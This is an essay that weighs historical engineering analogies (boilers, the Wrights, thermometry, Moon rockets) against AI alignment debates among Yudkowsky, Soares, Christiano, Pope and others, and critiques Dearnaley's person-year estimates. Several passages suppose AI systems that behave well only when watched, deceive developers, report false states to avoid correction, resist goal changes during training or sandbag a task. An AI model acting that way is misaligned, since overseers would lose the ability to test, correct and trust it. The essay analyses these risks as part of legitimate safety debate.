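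Thermodynamics deserves very little credit for making boilers safer. Clausius and Thomson had finished its main laws half a century before the 1905 boiler explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts. Boilers became safer because engineers tested materials, investigated accidents, and made builders leave a large margin for things they did not know. If AI is like this, a theory of why neural networks learn so well might do less for safety than routine work on how they fail.

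### What the Wrights measured

In 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright had a glider that flew badly. They had designed it with the usual formula for lift,

L = kSV²C,

where L is the lift in pounds, S the area of the wings in square feet and V the airspeed in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant k describes how hard air pushes on a surface, and most people used 0.005, a value that goes back to a paper on windmills by the same John Smeaton who tested steam engines.

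The Wrights concluded from their glider's behaviour that k was about 0.0033. The glider had 290 square feet of wing and weighed about 240 pounds with a pilot. If C is 0.5, the old constant predicts 290 pounds of lift in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, which is enough to fly, but the corrected one predicts 191, which is too little to get off the ground.

They also doubted the published values of C, so that autumn they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan. They tried about 200 model wings and measured several dozen of them carefully. Their balance, made from hacksaw blades and bicycle-spoke wire, compared the lift on a model wing with the push of the same wind on flat plates, so they could find C without knowing k or the exact speed of the air. They learned, among other things, that long, narrow wings produce less drag for the same lift than short, wide ones. In 1902, they made between 700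 and 1,000 glides with a new design based on these results, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine.

Theorists could have offered the Wrights little. Mathematicians had known equations for the flow of air since the 1840s, but nobody could solve them for a wing. Jean le Rond d'Alembert had proved in 1752 that a body moving through an ideal fluid without friction meets no resistance. A rule derived from Newton's *Principia* gives a flat wing at 5 degrees to the wind a lift coefficient of 0.015, when the true value for a wing of the Wrights' proportions is about 0.4. Martin Kutta published an important part of the modern theory of lift in 1902, but the Wrights did not use it. Ludwig Prandtl explained much of air resistance in 1904.

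The aeroplane came before the theory of the wing, as LeCun says, but the Wrights had Newton's laws of motion, a formula of the right form and better data than anyone else. Smeaton, Watt and the Wrights did the kind of careful experiments that Rahimi was asking for, and their success supports him at least as much as it supports LeCun.

The failure of Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, illustrates the risk of running fewer trials. He flew unpiloted models in 1896, then built a full-sized aircraft with $50,000 from the War Department and launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac. The aircraft fell into the river in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had practised for years by gliding low over soft sand, where a bad landing usually meant an afternoon of repairs.

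### Measuring temperature before knowing what it is

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a different way to make progress without a theory. A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking that requires comparing its volume with the true temperature, which takes a thermometer. Different liquids also give different readings. Suppose a maker marks 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water on mercury, alcohol and water thermometers, and divides each scale evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26.

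People first judged temperature by their own sense of hot and cold. That was good enough to show that liquids in a tube rise when they get warmer, and once people trusted the tube, they used it to correct their senses. (Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water.) Then they needed fixed points. Boiling water was an imperfect one, because its temperature varies with the vessel and the air pressure. In 1777, a committee of the Royal Society recommended putting the thermometer in the steam above the water, where the temperature was steadier.

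In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found a way to choose between thermometers without knowing the true temperature. The French government had commissioned him to measure the properties of steam for engine builders. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Thermometers filled with air agreed even when he changed the density of the air, so he used those. Thomson, who had worked in Regnault's laboratory, later used Carnot's theory to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

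This is nearly the reverse of MIRI's deconfusion, because the definition came last. An alignment researcher who followed Regnault would test measures of honesty before settling what it means for a machine to be honest. Suppose she has three: people's ratings, questions with known answers, and signals inside the network that tend to accompany false statements. She could check whether each measure gives the same result when she changes something that should make no difference, such as the wording or language of a question. She would drop the measures that failed and check the rest against one another for errors.

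Regnault's test cannot catch an error that all the instruments share. Mercury expands the same way whether or not anyone is reading the thermometer, but an AI that recognises a test may behave better during it. All three measures could then agree and still be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this problem in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that AI systems still sometimes mistake tests for reality, but that this is already starting to end.

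### "An alchemy, not a science"

The book argues that companies would cause human extinction if they built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's methods. Its eleventh chapter, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, covers the companies' plans for aligning one. Rahimi had used "alchemy" for a method that gets results, but Yudkowsky and Soares use it for a field so immature that none of its plans can work. They say that if alchemists in the year 1100 had half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, all of them were going to fail, and that physicians who believed in the four humours had no chance of curing rabies. They are therefore not reassured that AI companies have several plans for alignment.

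They say experts in a mature field would know what forces shape an AI's internal workings and how those forces change as the AI gets smarter or its surroundings change. These experts would have competing theories and test them against detailed observations. They would know which parts of the AI's thinking to monitor and what each signal meant, and they could explain a disaster afterwards. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they add that the field has not shown it can tell good plans from bad ones.

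Their main example of measurement without understanding is the *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its builder, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with strain gauges and acoustic sensors to warn of failure. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the instruments recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody treated it as an emergency, and the *Titan* made a few more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board.

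This is a good example of a warning that people could not interpret. Even without a mature theory of carbon fibre, OceanGate could have learned what the gauges show shortly before a failure by building a dozen hulls and cycling each one under pressure until it broke. Engineers also had enough theory to object in advance. OceanGate's director of marine operations warned in 2018 that monitoring was not enough, and the company fired him.

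The historical examples are less convincing. No chemical process can turn lead into gold, so better alchemists would have failed too. By contrast, *IABIED Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alignment is possible in principle. Louis Pasteur had a treatment for rabies in 1885 without being able to see the virus or knowing what it was. He weakened the infection by drying the spinal cords of infected rabbits, tested the result on dogs, and then gave it to a boy who had been bitten by a dog. Pasteur had the germ theory of disease, so he was well past the four humours, but he was still a long way from the maturity that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

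Clara Collier's September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, says the book is wrong about alchemists as well. Early modern alchemical texts are full of very specific procedures, and Isaac Newton's alchemical writings read much like his physics. Synced (2017), in its report on Rahimi's speech, had credited Newton with helping to end alchemy. Collier's point doesn't weaken the argument much, since Newton took careful notes and still could not make gold.

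Collier's main reply is better. She argues that the disagreement is about facts, particularly how fast AI will improve and how much each year's systems will resemble the next year's. Most alignment researchers expect enough continuity that work on present systems will carry over to later ones. If they are right, people get more than one attempt. She says Yudkowsky and Soares assume otherwise and hardly defend the assumption in their book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly argues that step-by-step safety work could keep its value if there is no clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop. *Contra Collier on IABIED* defends the book by arguing that an AI able to take over the world would still do so if people got it wrong, however gradually it arrived.

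Whichever side is right about the second attempt, Collier's reply undermines the inference that alignment research is doomed because it is immature. Steam engineering was also immature when Newcomen's successors improved his engine. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that alignment researchers can't learn the way engine builders did.

In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work people can do now is insufficient. A commenter asked in reply why anyone should be confident that it is sufficient. Boiler engineers eventually took the commenter's approach, with a code that required builders to show a safety margin of five. They could say what that margin meant, but nobody has a comparable number for an AI.

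### Failures people can learn from

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the successful cases as typical. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in answer to people who say their work will destroy the world. They argue that cars, planes and electricity became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that OpenAI made its language models far more controllable in the same way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

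Building before understanding does work when failures are local, visible and repeatable. A boiler explosion met all three conditions because it killed people nearby but left others to investigate, it was obvious, and there were thousands of similar boilers to compare. Submarine failures nearly met them too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that early submarines often flooded or exploded, and that builders learned from this. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the *Thresher*, with 129 people on board. It then set up a strict certification programme and has not lost a submarine that went through it.

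Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. The comparison is apt because a cipher that an enemy has broken looks to its users exactly like one that works. German forces used the Enigma machine daily throughout the Second World War while the British read their messages. The Germans learned almost nothing about its main weaknesses from this experience, because the British kept their success secret. An AI that behaved well only when it thought people were watching would put its developers in the same position. They would grow more confident with each day of use while learning almost nothing about its main flaw.

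Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, a family of gases, to replace refrigerator gases that were poisonous or flammable. The new gases passed every test that anyone could do in a kitchen, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects the whole planet. The failure eventually became visible, but it was not local. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the damage in 1974, eleven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. They could do so because they already had a good theory of how sunlight breaks such molecules apart.

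## Where does training an AI differ from aiming a rocket?

If a rocket misses the Moon, its builders can launch another, but a mistake with a very powerful AI might leave nobody able to correct it. Even with chlorofluorocarbons, which did global damage, governments had time to ban the gases after scientists discovered the damage. *The Rocket Alignment Problem* never mentions this difference between rockets and AI. Its character Beth calls aiming the most urgent problem because it will take the most work, which doesn't explain why anyone has to solve it before the first launch.

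Some readers noticed that the dialogue leaves out the premise that a first failure could be catastrophic. One wrote extra lines in which Beth warns that the first rocket to fly very high and miss will destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun, and Alfonso finds this alarmist and far-fetched. Another reader explained that, without the premise, a sceptic could say that if conditions are different in space, people will find out by sending things there, which sounds more efficient than worrying about cannonballs. A defender answered that the dialogue only describes a type of research, and that others had argued elsewhere for getting AI right the first time.

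### One chance or many

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.) One of his examples is a system that can get onto the internet without permission and use hacked computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems, but no one would be left to learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

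He thinks practically all of the danger comes from this. If people had unlimited retries, he would expect them to work out which ideas are good within a hundred years, and those ideas might even be simple. He says that with a textbook from a century in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

He compares this to a change in the design of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through an S-shaped function called the sigmoid. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of that function, along with other factors. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so over ten layers the slope alone shrinks the signal to at most (1/4)¹⁰ of its size, about a millionth. The function max(x, 0) has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the signal there.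 This fix is very simple, but researchers took decades to adopt it, even though they could fail and try again as often as they liked.

Yudkowsky doubts that developers can learn everything they need to know from weaker systems. If they could, needing to succeed on the first critical try would matter much less. Developers have to train a system in conditions where it can't do serious harm, then hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions where it can. Some problems may also appear late. For example, only a fairly sophisticated AI would behave well in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem appears about as early as the average problem, around half of all the problems will first appear after it. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still work on stronger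 systems.

In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, and they have standards for understanding networks, though they can't yet meet them. He also sees no reason to expect a sudden leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

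He replies to the point about late problems that the order in which problems appear shouldn't much change the chance of solving them all. Developers who fail to solve deception lose regardless of the other problems, and those who solve it can then study the rest. This argument works if developers can tell whether they have solved deception and still have time left afterwards. If they wrongly believe they have solved it, the remaining problems stay hidden.

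The two sides might not be able to settle this by experiment in time. In an earlier exchange, an opponent suggested they could at least agree that the difficulty of these problems was an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test the disagreement before "the mission-critical stage". If simple systems went wrong, the opponent could say that more predictive power would fix them, and Yudkowsky could agree but still worry that the world would end before that happened.

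Christiano shares some of this worry. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

If the premise is right that AI allows only one critical try, it leaves less room for failure than rocketry, where all seven attempts to reach the Moon in 1958 failed and the engineers carried on. But having only one chance is a different problem from lacking concepts. Those engineers had a complete theory of gravity, and they would still have been in serious trouble if their first failure had been final. Someone who fears the first critical try could therefore reasonably ask for slower development or much more testing, whether or not alignment still lacks its basic concepts.

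### The Starship argument

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched the Starship rocket on its first full test flight. It went out of control and broke apart about four minutes after launch. Nobody was hurt. Yudkowsky commented on Twitter that solving alignment would be like Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, landing Starship safely on the first attempt. Many people, including the investor Paul Graham, objected that SpaceX didn't need to do that, because losing an uncrewed rocket was acceptable and a sensible way to learn.

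The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the idea behind the tweet but agreed that the tweet had failed to communicate it. He took Yudkowsky to mean that Musk could not have landed the rocket even if he had been obliged to, because people aren't capable of that sort of thing, and not that Musk should have landed it.

One critic replied that this was wrong even if aligning a powerful AI is exactly as hard as flying such a rocket correctly the first time, because what matters is how much more it costs to succeed without a failed flight. An extra 10% would be manageable, and even double the cost would be far from doom, but ten times the cost would create a hard political problem. In the critic's view, SpaceX's decision to risk a failure suggests only that avoiding one would have cost at least 1%, or maybe 10%, more. The critic also thought the whole argument depended on confusing "no opportunity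 to experiment" with "can't retry if you fail", which is the same objection Christiano made.

Another participant suggested that the chance of failure might be inversely proportional to the money and time spent, so that cutting it from 10% to 1% takes ten times as much. On this rule, a project that starts with a 90% chance of failure can get to 45% by doubling its budget, but needs ninety times its budget to reach 1%. The budget needed therefore depends heavily on how much safety people require, and Yudkowsky requires surprisingly little. In the list that MIRI published, he says he would accept a powerful AI that did some huge and useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He would presumably deny that the rule applies, because spending more helps only when people know roughly what to spend it on. Whether people know that for AI is the point in dispute,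 and a rocket's success or failure can't settle it.

Commenters also argued about what a very competent organisation would do. One said that anyone who could fly Starship perfectly the first time would attempt something harder, because people who never fail are choosing problems that are too easy. Another asked whether a trapeze artist who works without a net and never falls should therefore try a harder act.

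The launch is better evidence about haste. According to Mowshowitz, SpaceX launched without its intended pad because nobody wanted to wait for it, though the company was hardly in a race with anyone. The engines tore up the pad SpaceX used instead and spread debris and dust much farther than anyone had projected. The Federal Aviation Administration then grounded Starship while it investigated. The rocket flew again that November, and on the fifth flight, in October 2024, SpaceX caught the returning booster at the launch tower. This shows how well trial and error works when people survive their errors. AI companies are under much more pressure to hurry than SpaceX was.

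### A target that nobody has fully described

Engineers can look up where the Moon will be, but there is no such table for what people want from an AI, and anyone who tries to write it down leaves things out. In an early essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone whose mother is trapped in a building and who wishes for her to be farther from its centre. A genie could grant this wish by throwing her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

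Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made this part of the problem look easier. GPT-4 generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. When asked whether an outcome was good or bad, it answered about as sensibly as an average person. Barnett thought developers could soon refer an AI to such a model as an adequate stand-in for human judgement, instead of writing out human values by hand.

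He argued that MIRI had expected two difficulties, specifying the right goal and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looked smaller. He said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had ever expected AI to be unable to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguishes what an AI can predict from what it prefers. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and they don't know how to put anything into those preferences reliably. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but they were never the main obstacle to building it.

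Barnett accepted a summary of his position as the claim that a program can now call GPT and ask it what is good. Someone replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, as another participant pointed out. A person on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about its situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

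A more technical objection is that a network's better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose training favours goals that are simple to describe in terms of what the network already knows, and each extra bit in the description halves a goal's likelihood. If the intended goal takes 50 bits to describe and an unwanted goal that earns the same rewards takes 40, the unwanted one is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely. If a better model of the world shortens both descriptions by 20 bits, the ratio stays the same. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The intended goal could just as well have the shorter description, and then the odds would favour it.

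Barnett's evidence is good, but it is about the choice of target, and the rocket comparison is mainly about steering. Soares's diamond benchmark leaves out human values altogether. GPT-4's judgement is like an excellent map of the Moon, which would help pilots recognise places to land. In the dialogue, Alfonso suggests studying the Moon through telescopes for this purpose, and Beth thinks it is much too early for that.

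Still, a map doesn't affect where a rocket goes unless someone steers by it, whereas the weights that hold a neural network's knowledge of what people want also produce its behaviour, so training may connect the two. One participant asked those who say that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences how they know it doesn't have any. The question is fair because, without a way to tell from a network's workings whether it has a goal or merely understands one, people can only judge from its behaviour, and they disagree about how far they can trust present behaviour to carry over to stronger systems.

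### A vehicle that can react to its engineers

Engineers who tracked a Moon probe had to allow for noise in the signal, but not for the probe reporting a false position to avoid a correction. A capable AI could do something like that, because it can model its developers and predict how they will respond if they dislike its behaviour. It might also help design its successor. One reader of the dialogue compared a self-improving AI to a Saturn V that used its exhaust to melt down and recast parts of itself on the way to the Moon. Engineers could model the real Saturn V because each part kept the same function throughout the flight.

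An AI may build another AI, and the new one would need to keep the same goals. MIRI studied tiling agents for this reason, but the problem has no counterpart in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" because a rocket doesn't have to build another rocket that heads for the same place. The comparison therefore leaves out one of the better arguments for the research it was written to explain.

Christiano and others think the danger is smaller than it sounds. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says AI systems will probably improve AI the way people do, through research, and will get better at it gradually. He also points out that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which weeds out any that hide their abilities. Before anyone has an AI that can build advanced nanotechnology, they should have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

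Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, argued in 2023 that training an AI is unlike both rocketry and computer security. Attackers adapt, so a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't become less reliable with use, because nothing in the training process is searching for its weak points. Pope admitted that a bad enough failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI, but he thought developers should aim to avoid creating one rather than look for a method that could withstand one. Yudkowsky has the same aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

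Pope's argument is convincing for a network that has no goals yet. It is weaker if a network acquires goals partway through training and understands that training could change them, because the network would then be an adversary for the rest of training. Nobody can predict when this would happen, if at all.

Developers also have advantages that rocket engineers lack. They can copy an AI exactly, return it to an earlier state, and run the same test thousands of times with one detail changed. They can read every number inside it, though they understand few of them. Pope added that people can often rearrange or swap parts of a network without ruining it, whereas a rocket with rearranged parts would probably explode. A commenter objected that rockets must have many interchangeable parts too. An AI is therefore much easier to experiment on than a rocket, but the results are harder to trust if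 the AI can tell it is being tested.

### Which way do mistakes point?

On a podcast in early 2023, Yudkowsky said he was certainly wrong about something, but he didn't think this should comfort anybody. People building their first rocket will be wrong about something too, he said, and it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

The rocket equation makes it possible to work out how surprising. Take a rocket that weighs four times as much with fuel as without and expels its exhaust at 2.5 km/s. If we ignore air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the burn, it reaches 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.5 km/s. With half the fuel, it weighs only 2.5 times as much as when empty. To go twice as high, it needs √2 times the original speed (treating gravity as constant), or 4.9 km/s. Its exhaust would have to leave at

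4.9 / ln 2.5 ≈ 5.3 km/s,

more than twice what the designers thought, and well above the 4.4 km/s that hydrogen and oxygen can give. Nobody makes that mistake by accident.

Two real attempts to reach the Moon support Yudkowsky's argument even better than his own example does. Luna 1 and Ranger 3 both missed because their launchers gave them too much speed, which shows that a rocket can miss a narrow target even when it performs better than planned.

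Pope accepted this reasoning for engineers who are confident that their rocket will work, but not for Yudkowsky, an outside critic who gives several reasons why the rocket will fail. If the engineers are wrong about something, the rocket is less likely to work, but if the critic is wrong, it is more likely to. In 1920, a *New York Times* editorial mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard because a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum. Rockets don't need anything to push against, so spaceflight was easier than the writer thought.

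Critics can also overlook solutions. Someone discussing Pope's argument gave the example of re-entry: a forecaster who foresaw the heat, but not the invention of better heat-resistant tiles, would be too pessimistic. Pope mentioned similar cases in machine learning. Theorists wrongly expected very large networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new. Yudkowsky himself had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, could not have worked the first time. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, said that they did work the first time, and that it took him less than a day.

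Pope is right that correcting a critic's mistake should raise the estimated chance of success, but the increase may be small. Suppose a critic believes in five independent obstacles, each with a 50% chance of being fatal. The chance of getting past all of them is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If one turns out to be imaginary, the chance doubles, but only to about 6%. To justify staying so pessimistic, the critic needs real, independent reasons to believe in the other four obstacles. If all five depend on one assumption, such as a sudden leap in capability, and that assumption is wrong, all five disappear together.

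Yudkowsky could also argue that success is a narrow target, so most designs fail for reasons nobody has listed. We can calculate that a Moon rocket's launch speed has to be right to within about 0.03%, but no one has a similar figure for AI. The rocket example is persuasive because we have a theory that lets us calculate the margin for error, and alignment supposedly lacks such a theory.

### What the comparison can still do

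The dialogue is still useful despite these differences. Several readers said it first helped them understand why MIRI studied such abstract problems. One of them had assumed that MIRI was trying to prevent specific failures it expected in future systems, and could not see how the mathematics would help. Beth's cannonball example shows how a missing concept can leave someone unable to solve a simple problem, and why that person might set the real machine aside for a while.

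But another reader, who already trusted MIRI a good deal, came away less convinced of the value of its research and couldn't see why the analogy should count as strong evidence that MIRI was right. It shouldn't, because Yudkowsky could have written the same dialogue, with the same confused Alfonso, whether alignment lacks basic theory, as rocketry would without calculus, or only needs a lot of careful engineering. A defender of the dialogue likewise described it as an attempt to convey how MIRI thinks without arguing that MIRI is correct.

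Christiano thinks MIRI's lack of progress is only weak evidence that alignment is hard. Very few people had worked on the problem by 2022, and he doubts that MIRI could have made significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concludes that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, though he says it may well be very hard.

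## How much research would each comparison imply?

In 2023, Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. Its five marks are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Curves above the scale show how likely different groups consider each level of difficulty. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* later divided the same scale more finely.

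Olah's labels don't make clear what the scale measures. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses it to distinguish kinds of problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he places alignment near the easy end if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. He thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, because nobody has yet had to oversee an AI whose work is too complicated for people to check. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. Other people use the scale to measure the amount of work required, and one of them has tried to estimate that amount.

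### Counting person-years

In March 2026, Roger Dearnaley posted *How hard a problem is alignment* on the online forum LessWrong. It estimates the work behind each mark in person-years (one person working full-time for a year). Language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, produced most of the figures. They are Fermi estimates, made by multiplying a few rough guesses, so they may be several times too high or too low.

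| Task | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 1971 to 2026 | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 2001 to 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The steam estimate is less reliable than it looks. Boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of it, at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years. That would actually come to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, so Claude either assumed far fewer inspectors in the early years or made a mistake. The count also stops in 1900, by which time Dearnaley considers steam engines reasonably safe, although boilers were still exploding often a decade later.

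For alignment, Dearnaley relied mostly on Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counted about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. He asked the models to allow for academics and part-time researchers, whom McAleese had left out. One of Claude's answers was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000. Dearnaley could not find out why they disagreed so much, and considered whether one model was deliberately doing the task badly. He took the lowest and highest figures from all the answers, added a little for research on how neural networks learn, and used a middle value of about 10,000 person-years.

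The low end is easy to check. McAleese found that the number of technical researchers was growing by 21% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, the total up to 2025 would be

600 × (1 + 1/1.21 + 1/1.21² + …) = 600 × 1.21/0.21 ≈ 3,500 person-years.

One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions had always been upwards and suggested that the true headcount was 50% to 100% higher, which would bring the total to between 5,000 and 7,000. Reaching 27,000 would require nearly eight times as many people as McAleese counted, or a much broader definition of alignment research.

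### What the figures add up to

Dearnaley's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one leaves out the routine work. If progress is proportional to effort, then

total work = work so far ÷ share done.

With 10,000 person-years spent, this gives 100,000 at 10% and 50,000 at 20%. Either total is more than steam safety took, and no more than 3% of what rocketry took. (Strictly, the 50,000 covers only the part that isn't routine, since that is the part he thinks might be 20% done.)

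Dearnaley reaches the same region of the scale by comparing the fields after equal effort. By his count, steam safety had taken 10,000 person-years by the 1880s, when the work was nearly done. Rocketry had taken as many by about 1950, when American engineers were still test-firing captured German V-2 missiles. He judges that alignment is behind where steam safety was at that point and ahead of where rocketry was. He thinks it is ahead of rocketry because investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control powerful AI, whereas nobody was making a comparable bet on Moon rockets. This evidence is weak, because investors are betting mainly that companies can build powerful AI rather than that they can control it.

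The total depends heavily on both inputs:

| Share done | 3,600 spent | 10,000 spent | 27,000 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9,000 | 25,000 | 67,500 |
| 20% | 18,000 | 50,000 | 135,000 |
| 10% | 36,000 | 100,000 | 270,000 |
| 1% | 360,000 | 1 million | 2.7 million |
| 0.1% | 3.6 million | 10 million | 27 million |

Dearnaley is fairly certain that less than 40% of the alignment work has been done, but the method doesn't rule out 1% or 0.1%. At 1%, alignment would take between a tenth and three-quarters of the work that rocketry took, and at 0.1% it would be as big as Apollo or bigger. The estimate of work already done spans a factor of 7.5, and better records could narrow it. But the result depends mostly on the share done, which is a guess.

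Rocketry shows how far off such a guess can be. In 1950, engineers had the theory of orbits, the rocket equation and a missile that could fly 200 miles. If one of them had guessed that the work of reaching the Moon was 10% done, the same calculation would have given a total of 100,000 person-years, about 35 times too few. Only 0.3% of the eventual labour had been done. NASA's programmes of 1958 to 1972 account for about 97% of the rocketry total.

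One reader objected that researchers now get more done in a year than people did in the nineteenth century, because they have better tools and share results faster. Dearnaley answered that his 10% already reflects this, since it rests mostly on progress in the last five years. That is a fair defence of the total for alignment, but it doesn't support the comparison with steam, because if a researcher today does the work of ten Victorian engineers, 100,000 person-years now would equal a million of theirs.

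### When an idea is missing

Some problems are labour-limited, meaning that people know roughly what to do and more workers would finish it sooner. Others are idea-limited, meaning that nobody can get much further without a new idea. Olah's scale mixes the two. Dearnaley guesses, very arbitrarily by his own account, that P versus NP will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total. That is about as much as steam safety and far less than Apollo, yet Olah places the problem beyond Apollo on his scale. Dearnaley concludes that past Apollo, the scale switches from measuring work to measuring how much a problem needs the kind of paradigm shift that governments can't get by hiring more people.

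A comment on McAleese's analysis compares the roughly 400,000 people who worked on Apollo with the one person, Newton, behind the law of gravitation. Dearnaley's rocketry figure starts in 1903, so it leaves Newton out. Even the early rocket pioneers, from Tsiolkovsky onwards, contributed only 250 to 350 person-years, less than 0.01% of the total. The ideas took almost no labour, but without them the rest of the labour would have been of little use for reaching the Moon.

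If alignment is like mechanics before Newton, it is held back by a lack of ideas, and most of the 10,000 person-years may not count. McAleese's list includes roughly 600 technical researchers, of whom eight worked at groups he classed under agent foundations. Someone who thinks the missing idea will come from agent foundations would conclude that the field has barely started, however many people it employs.

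Dearnaley doubts this. He thinks that putting alignment in the same class as P versus NP requires believing that much of today's work will be useless for superintelligence, and that success depends on an abstract advance that few people, if any, are pursuing. Safety work in most fields consists of adding precautions and patching holes until the risk is low enough, and he expects AI to resemble aviation or nuclear power more than cryptography. But he admits that patching may require some body of knowledge to succeed, just as air safety requires aerodynamics. He says the same of steam and thermodynamics, but that example is less convincing because testing and wide safety margins made boilers much safer.

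A reader of "The Rocket Alignment Problem" asked whether alignment was really at the stage before calculus. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered that the dialogue was meant to show the type of difficulty, not its size. He said someone in the dialogue's world would find it extremely hard to tell whether "logical undiscreteness" was four years away or twenty. He thought predictions would become much more reasonable once people understood in principle how to align an AI and only had to deal with the practical snags.

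Dearnaley's method has a serious problem. People can estimate how much of the work is done when they can list what remains, but they can list what remains only if no important idea is missing. His estimate of 10% to 20% is therefore informative if alignment is limited by labour rather than by missing ideas, but he can't use it to show that alignment is limited in that way.

### Work that has to wait its turn

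Even when people know what to do, they may have to do it one step at a time. Soares illustrated this with an invented example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of them into separate five-year projects, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take one person 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. Four people work on the long projects, and 36 others can finish all the short ones in the same 25 years. Forty people would therefore need 25 years, and forty thousand would not finish any sooner.

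Soares thinks theoretical work is especially hard to speed up. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, they won't fit into five years on any budget. He has also complained that alignment researchers don't "stack", since each talented newcomer tends to start a new line of research instead of speeding up an old one. This matters less if the field is searching for an idea, because more people can try more directions at once, though each attempt still takes time.

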